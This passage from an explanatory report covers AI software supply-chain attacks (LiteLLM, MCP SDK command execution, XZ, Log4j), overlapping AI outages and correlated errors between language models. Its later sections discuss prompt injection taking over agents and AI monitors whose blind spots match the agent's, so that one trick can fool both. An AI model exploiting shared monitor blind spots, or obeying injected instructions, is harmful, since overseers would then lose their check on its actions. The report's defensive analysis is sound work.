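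The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. LiteLLM also distributes ready-to-run copies of its program through two other registries, and the malicious copies there stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people who had access. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

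### One design choice in four languages

When an MCP application starts a local tool server, the official MCP SDKs by design run whatever command the application's settings contain. People argued over this design in April 2026.

The SDK doesn't check whether the command starts a tool server before running it. If it doesn't, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run, as Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* explains. That is safe as long as the firm writes its own settings, but dangerous if an outsider can change them, for example through a public form for adding tools or by tricking a coding assistant into editing the file.

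OX Security, which sells software security products, said in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP has a critical vulnerability at its core. It named the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs as affected. If OX Security is right, two firms that use different SDKs can have the same weakness even though they share no code, because all four SDKs follow the same design.

OX's three figures measure different things. The 150 million is the number of SDK downloads, including those for applications whose settings outsiders can't reach. About 7,000 servers were accessible from the public internet. The total of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances must be an estimate, since outsiders can't count programs on private machines. It is nearly 30 times the number of public servers, and Computing repeats it without showing how it was calculated. It is best treated as an upper limit.

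OX's tests are more convincing than these totals. SecurityWeek reports that developers accepted more than 30 of OX's disclosures and repaired more than ten serious flaws. The researchers ran commands on six live services run by companies with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

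Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE* reports that the company considers the launch method a secure default and leaves developers to check inputs. Several applications have since fixed their own use of the method, but the SDKs still work the same way.

So many separate teams have made the same mistake that the default is probably too easy to misuse. Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs has to be able to start them, and that the SDK can't determine which ones a firm trusts. But an SDK could block every command that the developer hadn't put on a list of permitted ones. Developers who need more freedom could turn the check off, and the others would be safer even if they didn't know about the problem.

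An SDK fix protects an application only after its developer installs the new version, so OX overstated the effect of a central fix when it claimed that one "would have instantly protected millions of downstream users". If SDK users behave like LiteLLM's did in March, at least half of installs wouldn't get a new version automatically. Still, one central fix would reach more applications than 30 separate disclosures, because OX can't contact developers whose applications it has never examined.

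A different attack shows how separate code can limit the damage. On 11 May 2026 researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including Mistral AI's Python SDK. LiteLLM's May *Security Update* (2026) explains that the LiteLLM gateway was safe because it doesn't install Mistral's SDK. The gateway instead sends requests directly to Mistral's servers, using the same interface as Mistral's other customers.

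### Log4j and XZ Utils

Two older cases show how slowly fixes can spread, and how much the discovery of an attack can depend on luck.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that had been in the code since 2013. If an attacker could get a program to log a certain kind of text, the program might fetch and run the attacker's code. The developers had a fix ready almost immediately but needed several more releases that month to complete it.

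Getting the fix to users was much harder. Google's engineers found more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the flawed code, most of them indirectly. A fix might have to pass through five packages, each with its own maintainer, before it reached the program a firm ran. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Nobody could quarantine the old versions without breaking programs that needed them.

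XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. An attacker spent about two years earning the trust of its maintainer, then hid a backdoor in a February 2024 release. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it 34 days later because logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then, it had mostly reached test versions and frequently updated editions of Linux. The stable editions did not include it because they hold new packages back for much longer.

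In both the XZ attack and the March LiteLLM attack, someone noticed an unintended side effect. Someone is more likely to notice when many people run the same code. Suppose one install in 50,000 leads somebody to investigate and report the malware. The first report would then take about an hour on average at 780 installs a minute, but about two months at 780 installs a day.

The average number of installs before the first report is 50,000 in both cases. A popular package therefore has as many victims before discovery as a less popular one, but they are a smaller share of its users, so any one firm that runs it is less likely to be among them. This advantage disappears if the attacker leaves no side effects.

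### Waiting three days

PyPI recommends that developers set their installation tools to ignore any release less than three days old. Users with that setting would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI had blocked the malicious versions within three hours. A three-day delay would not have been enough to avoid the XZ compromise.

If everyone waited, fewer people would run new code when it came out, so crashes like those in March would reveal less malware. PyPI can partly rely on security researchers, who scan new packages without waiting for users to complain, but the researchers would have to find more of the malware themselves.

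The more serious drawback is that urgent fixes also arrive three days late. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a firm installs software and how quickly attackers exploit known flaws. A firm that installed the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time would have had about an 11% chance of hitting the March period and a 7% chance of hitting the October one, for an expected 0.18 infections in the year.

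Suppose for illustration that the same firm needs ten urgent patches a year, so the delay leaves it exposed for an extra 30 days in total. If both kinds of break-in do the same damage, waiting does more harm than good when the chance of an attack through an unpatched flaw is above about 0.6% a day. A build server that installs LiteLLM every hour would have installed the malware both times, so its threshold is about 6.7% a day. The same delay can therefore suit one system and not another.

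AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing fixes. LiteLLM (2026) reports that attackers can now use a model to compare two releases and identify the flaw that the new one repairs. Attacks used to begin after the public warning about a flaw, but the company now assumes that they begin after the release.

Update tools can avoid holding back urgent fixes by exempting security updates from the delay, as the popular tools Dependabot and Renovate do by default. This works only if the tool can identify which updates are urgent. An attacker who controlled a project could present malware as a critical fix, so the exemption should apply only when someone outside the project has checked the security warning.

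### Version locks and short-lived credentials

A lock file records the exact version of every package an application uses and a fingerprint of each file. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copies were safe in March because they used locked versions of their dependencies and so never fetched the malicious packages.

The fingerprint is essential because firms that had specified only a version label for Trivy's add-on could still get malware after the attackers redirected the labels. A fingerprint of the original code would not have matched the malware.

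Version locking seems to have become more common since March, or at least fewer people now take the newest version immediately. Wiz's October count works out to about 480 downloads of the malicious version a minute. LiteLLM had about 2,200 downloads a minute in the 30 days to mid-November, so the malicious version accounted for roughly 21% of the usual traffic, compared with 40–50% in March. The comparison is rough because different organisations counted the downloads and the figure for usual traffic comes from a slightly later month.

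But a locked application also keeps its old flaws until somebody updates the locked versions. In the three months to mid-November, the most downloaded version of LiteLLM was 1.97.0, followed by 1.85.7, although the project had reached 1.110 by then. Firms therefore need a tool that checks their locked versions for known flaws and proposes updates.

With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, the build service proves which project it is building and receives a publishing token that soon expires. An attacker who steals the token has to use it almost at once, whereas a permanent token works until someone revokes it. This would have made the March attack much harder. It didn't help in October, because the attacker could make the official system publish a release. A signature had the same limitation, since it showed that LiteLLM's system had built the program but not that the program was safe.

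| Measure | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | XZ Utils | Log4j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day delay | avoids the malware | avoids the malware | too short | delays the fix, unless exempt |
| Lock file | works unless the firm updates during the attack | works unless the firm updates during the attack | works until the next update | keeps the flaw until someone updates |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | make the stolen token nearly useless | no help | no help | no help |

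### Getting a fix to everyone

An attacker can succeed by reaching a small fraction of a program's users, but a fix has to reach all of them. LiteLLM had this problem in the same month as the second attack. On 6 October, it completed a fix for a critical flaw that could let an outsider take control of some paying customers' gateways. It offered those customers the repaired version through a private registry before publishing it, to keep attackers from studying the fix.

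LiteLLM kept the fix secret for three weeks, a week longer than planned. The company said that setting up the private registry was easy, but it struggled to make sure that each customer knew about the fix and had installed it. Its engineers also had to build and publish every release twice, which took most of the three weeks. LiteLLM plans to make the registry permanent and is considering how to include people who use the free version. Until those users are included, they will have to wait for the public release, when attackers will also see the fix.

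A hosted gateway avoids most of this, because its operator can install a fix once for all its customers. LiteLLM's own hosted service was also not affected by the March attack. A small firm that rarely updates its software therefore has good reason to use a hosted gateway, even though a break-in there could expose every customer's keys at once.

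## How far separate AI providers and models fail together

A firm can keep a second AI provider ready in case the first has an outage, and it can have another company's model check its agent's judgement. Trout and colleagues gave backup providers as one reason why joint losses from AI may be smaller than market shares suggest. But a second provider or model helps only when it doesn't fail together with the first.

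### Three outages in one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for many users in overlapping periods. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies' status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

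| Service | Began | Ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:25 | 16:16 | an "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | an outage at SpaceXAI's compute centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | a routing error, fixed at about 15:17; no cause given for a second period of errors |

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, counting from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. This is probably an upper limit on the overlap, because OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes and the second period of errors began some time later.

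SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it rents computing power from SpaceX. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had a problem at roughly the same time as the outage, but hadn't said whether the two were related.

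In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it had agreed to use all of SpaceX's capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia AI chips. Anthropic said this would directly improve capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, so it didn't intend the chips only for training. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements that also cover a second site, Colossus II. Under these agreements, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can withdraw with 90 days' notice.

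We don't know which of Claude's requests ran in Memphis that morning. The research group Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June, but bases this on the announcement. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that distributes Anthropic's work among these suppliers and makes it less dependent on any one of them. If Memphis failed, this software could have moved the work elsewhere. That would explain why Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, but an unrelated fault would explain it equally well.

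SpaceXAI didn't specify which site had the outage. If Anthropic really had all of Colossus 1, an outage confined to that site wouldn't explain why Grok failed, so the shared cause would have to be at Colossus 2 or in something that both sites use.

The case for a link with OpenAI is weaker still. OpenAI's problems began more than an hour later, and the company attributed them to a routing error. Some news coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Microsoft's incident history for the region in question. CircleID reports that the public status pages of Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare showed no major incidents either. People who couldn't reach Claude may have moved to ChatGPT and increased its load, but nobody has published evidence that this caused errors.

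### What would establish a common cause

Coincidence looks unlikely at first. Notebookcheck cites company-reported availability over the previous 90 days of 99.4% for the Claude website and 99.64% for ChatGPT, or about 778 and 467 minutes of downtime. If the two failed independently, their expected overlap would be about 2.8 minutes in 90 days (0.006 × 0.0036 of the time). An overlap of 93 minutes is about 33 times that.

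This calculation overstates the case against coincidence. Outages probably cluster in American working hours, when demand is high and engineers release changes, so unrelated failures will overlap more often than calculated. We also chose this day because the overlap was so striking. Small incidents are frequent too. OpenAI logged 36 in July and 19 in August, nearly one a day, so two companies must often have incident notices open at once.

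Anthropic's server logs could show whether the Memphis outage caused Claude's errors. If it did, the errors should have started among requests sent to Memphis, within seconds of the failure there. Requests to Amazon's and Google's chips should have kept working, or failed only later under the extra load. If errors instead rose equally at every site, the fault was probably in Anthropic's own software.

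Status pages put the start of Claude's main problem a few minutes before Grok's, but companies often post times that lag behind the first errors, so the pages are too imprecise to show which failed first. Anthropic also logged a separate 19-minute problem with one model at 12:37, almost an hour before Grok failed. A few days earlier, Anthropic had blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different incident. It didn't do so this time, but that is only weak evidence against an outside cause, since it may have had commercial reasons not to blame a supplier.

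The AWS failure of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows what a documented common cause looks like. Amazon's published account traces it to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Other programs find DynamoDB through an address record, which an automated system keeps up to date. Three copies of the updating program ran in separate zones, so that the others could carry on if one failed. The failure went like this:

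1. One copy became unusually slow while it was applying an old set of addresses.
2. A second copy applied a newer set and started to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new set with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old set, which left DynamoDB's address record empty.

Programs could then no longer find the DynamoDB database. It was back in just under three hours, but AWS customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon. Many unrelated services failed, including Signal, Snapchat and the AI search company Perplexity, whose chief executive publicly named AWS as the cause.

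AWS named the part that broke and explained how the fault spread, and customers confirmed that they depended on it. There is no such evidence for 3 September. The AWS case also shows that backups can cause a failure, because the three copies were there for safety but caused the fault by interfering with one another.

### What a second provider is worth

A backup can be valuable even if it is far from independent. Suppose the 93 minutes were the only time in those 90 days when Claude and ChatGPT were down together. Someone who used Claude and could switch to ChatGPT immediately would have lost 93 minutes instead of 778, a reduction of 88%. The other 12% of Claude's downtime roughly corresponds to the shared part in the beta-factor model. Those 93 minutes are far more than the 2.8 expected if the two services failed independently, but a second subscription would still be good value.

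Firms that run their own agents might have done better, because their agents usually reach a model through an API, an interface for programs, rather than a chat website. The APIs for Claude and Grok had trouble on 3 September, but Notebookcheck's description of OpenAI's notice mentions only components of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI reported 99.94% availability for its APIs over the 90 days. Google recorded no incident for Gemini on 3 September, although some users complained of problems.

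A firm also has to be able to switch to its backup model. Ticong points out that an application tied to one provider's API needs failover logic set up in advance. A firm can test the switch by temporarily removing its main model and checking whether staff can finish the same task without new permissions or rebuilt prompts. If agents on the backup route skip the usual approvals, an outage at a model provider also creates a gap in oversight.

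A backup can also fail because too many customers need it at once. Suppose three providers have the same capacity and each runs at 80% of it. If one fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each would need 120% of its capacity. To absorb the failure, all three would have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity in normal times. Leaving at least a third of capacity idle is expensive when chips are scarce, and a customer can't easily find out whether its backup has enough to spare.

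Customers also can't easily see which providers share a supplier. A furniture shop that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup might think it had two independent providers, when some of its requests to both could be going to Memphis. These arrangements also change quickly. Forlini reports that Anthropic made a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026, and that around the end of September it began leasing capacity in data centres of its own. A firm that depends heavily on its backup should ask both providers where they run its requests, and ask again when the contracts are due for renewal.

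### Algorithmic monoculture

A firm notices an outage within minutes, but it may never discover that its backup model makes the same mistake as its main one, because both are working normally.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker alone. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person. If both use the same ranking, the first firm takes the top candidate and the second gets the runner-up. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it adds new information about the remaining candidates and may spot someone the algorithm wrongly ranked low. Each firm can still be better off using the algorithm, whatever the other does,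 so both adopt it and the overall quality of hiring falls.

*Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether different AI systems fail the same people. An applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's algorithm can try elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every firm's algorithm makes the same mistake. The paper compared how often people got a bad result from every system with how often this would happen if the systems erred independently. Systems with the same training data reliably failed the same people more often. The results for systems that shared an underlying model were mixed.

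By this reasoning, firms that use models from different companies should be safer. Two large studies from 2025 tested how different such models are.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

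On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random errors would match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the models' errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so it matters most when a firm treats matching answers as confirmation. It isn't the chance that both models get a question wrong, or that one errs when the other does.

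In the Helm data, a shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points, so using models from different companies helped little. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that the rate rises from about 60% to about 74% when two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Part of the explanation may be harmless, since accurate models rule out the implausible answers and, when they err, are left with the most plausible wrong one. But firms mostly buy accurate models, so the pairs they use are likely to be among those whose errors match more often.

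Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were unfairly excluded. In a second simulation, where firms had limited places, applicants who got jobs got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model, because candidates the model favoured had many offers to choose from.

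Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. In its simplest form, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree by chance on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

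Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because similar models were also more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy, a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for each judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

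Both studies used exam questions or ratings, whereas agents take actions over many steps. Goel and colleagues also say they haven't shown that similarity causes the bias. To show that, they would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

### Tests from 2026

The models in those studies are now old, but later tests have found similar results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 leading models, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%).

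A standard formula that uses only the correlation between pairs would predict 0.11%, about a thirtieth of the observed rate. The gap remained with only one model from each provider's family. Sixteen questions are few, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, 1.9%, is far above the prediction. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the gap, since correct answers are marked wrong when the key is wrong. If the result holds, a firm that compares its models only in pairs will badly underestimate how often they all fail together.

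*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

For numerical estimates, the correlation r between errors shows how many independent opinions n models are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

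*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough estimates of quantities. By this formula, 30 such models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.7. Models from the same family weren't noticeably more alike than models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations among human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent ones.

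### A monitor that misses what the agent misses

A company may use one model to run an agent and another to monitor it. Suppose the agent checks its own actions and fails to recognise 10% of the bad ones, and the monitor also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad actions get past both. If the monitor misses 60% of the actions that the agent misses, 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% get past both. The monitor misses 10% of bad actions in both cases, so a company that tests it separately wouldn't see the difference.

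Shared blind spots also make the monitor's approval weaker evidence that an action is good. Suppose 5% of the actions the agent considers are bad, and neither the agent nor the monitor ever rejects a good one. About 0.52% of the actions the agent approves are bad. Approval by an independent monitor lowers this to 0.05%, while approval by the monitor with shared blind spots lowers it only to 0.31%.

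The 60% in this example is invented and unrelated to Kim and colleagues' 60%, but it is plausible. If the agent and monitor had the error correlation of 0.46 from the 15-model test, about 5% of bad actions would pass both (0.1² + 0.46 × 0.1 × 0.9). That correlation was measured on exam questions, and it is uncertain whether it holds for bad actions.

A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better choice:

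| Monitor | Misses, of all bad actions | Misses, of those the agent missed | Bad actions that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Similar to the agent | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Less accurate but more different | 20% | 30% | 3% |

If the agent's own check works, the third monitor lets through half as many bad actions as the second, even though it misses twice as many on its own. If a malicious web page has taken control of the agent, only the monitor is left, and the third monitor would miss 20% of bad actions, compared with 10% for the second.

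Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes a similar argument about systems where many agents check one another. It calls the problem *monoculture collapse* and builds on the institute's earlier warning that a shared mistake can look like confirmation. Adding agents of the same kind only makes their agreement look more convincing. The institute advises overseers to treat unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning sign, and to combine AI judges with human review and fixed rules.

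The restriction to ambiguous cases is important. Accurate models usually agree because they are right, so an overseer who investigated every unanimous answer would have little time for anything else. The advice about fixed rules is stronger, because a fixed rule doesn't depend on what either model understands. If an agent and its monitor both misread €45 as €4,500, a cap on refunds will still stop the payment.

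Monitors may do better than exam results suggest. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that checking an action can be easier than choosing one. A monitor can also see different information from the agent. If it sees the proposed refund and the original order, but not the web page that tricked the agent, the page can't trick it directly. Even a copy of the agent's own model could then be a useful monitor. But attackers can look for text that fools both the agent and the monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, warns that tricks that work on one AI checker may also work on others.

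A firm can measure the overlap, but the usual tests don't. In the Claude Code experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. That figure doesn't measure how well it catches dangerous commands that the agent proposes itself without recognising the danger. To estimate that, a firm would have to find the agent's real mistakes by some means other than the monitor and count how many the monitor would have caught.

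### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers tried to get reliability from diversity long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Estimates of the system's reliability often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem. Most of the programs failed on fewer than one test in a thousand. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the million random tests, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two of those tests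 eight programs failed.

The students worked separately but went wrong in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Prysm and Teku, the two Ethereum programs that failed on the same outdated votes, are a more recent example. AI models are probably less independent than the students were, because their developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes train one model on another's output.

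However, Knight and Leveson disproved independence without showing that diversity is useless. On nearly all of those 1,255 tests, most of the 27 programs were still right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports a similar result for AI. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, combining different models made joint failures less common, but reliability improved by less than half of what independence would predict. The gain depended far more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts. In the example above, even the monitor that shares the agent's blind spots stops 40% of the bad actions that the agent misses. If each of those actions could cost thousands of euros, the monitor may well be worth paying for.

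How a firm combines the models also matters. A majority vote works badly when most of them share a mistake, as the Colombian test showed, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions. When deciding whether to let an agent act, a firm can therefore hold the action if any monitor objects. A shared mistake then gets through only if every monitor makes it.

The single-objection rule produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls a day, reviewing one monitor's flags took about 33 hours. If three independent monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of the calls, the reviews would take about 99 hours. Monitors that tend to raise the same false alarms would produce fewer in total, but they may well miss the same problems too. A firm could limit the extra review time by using the rule only for irreversible actions, such as large payments.

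*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how strongly the models' failures correlate, instead of assuming that models from different vendors fail independently, and repeating the measurement whenever one of the models changes. Providers update their models every few months, and two models with different blind spots may share them after an update.
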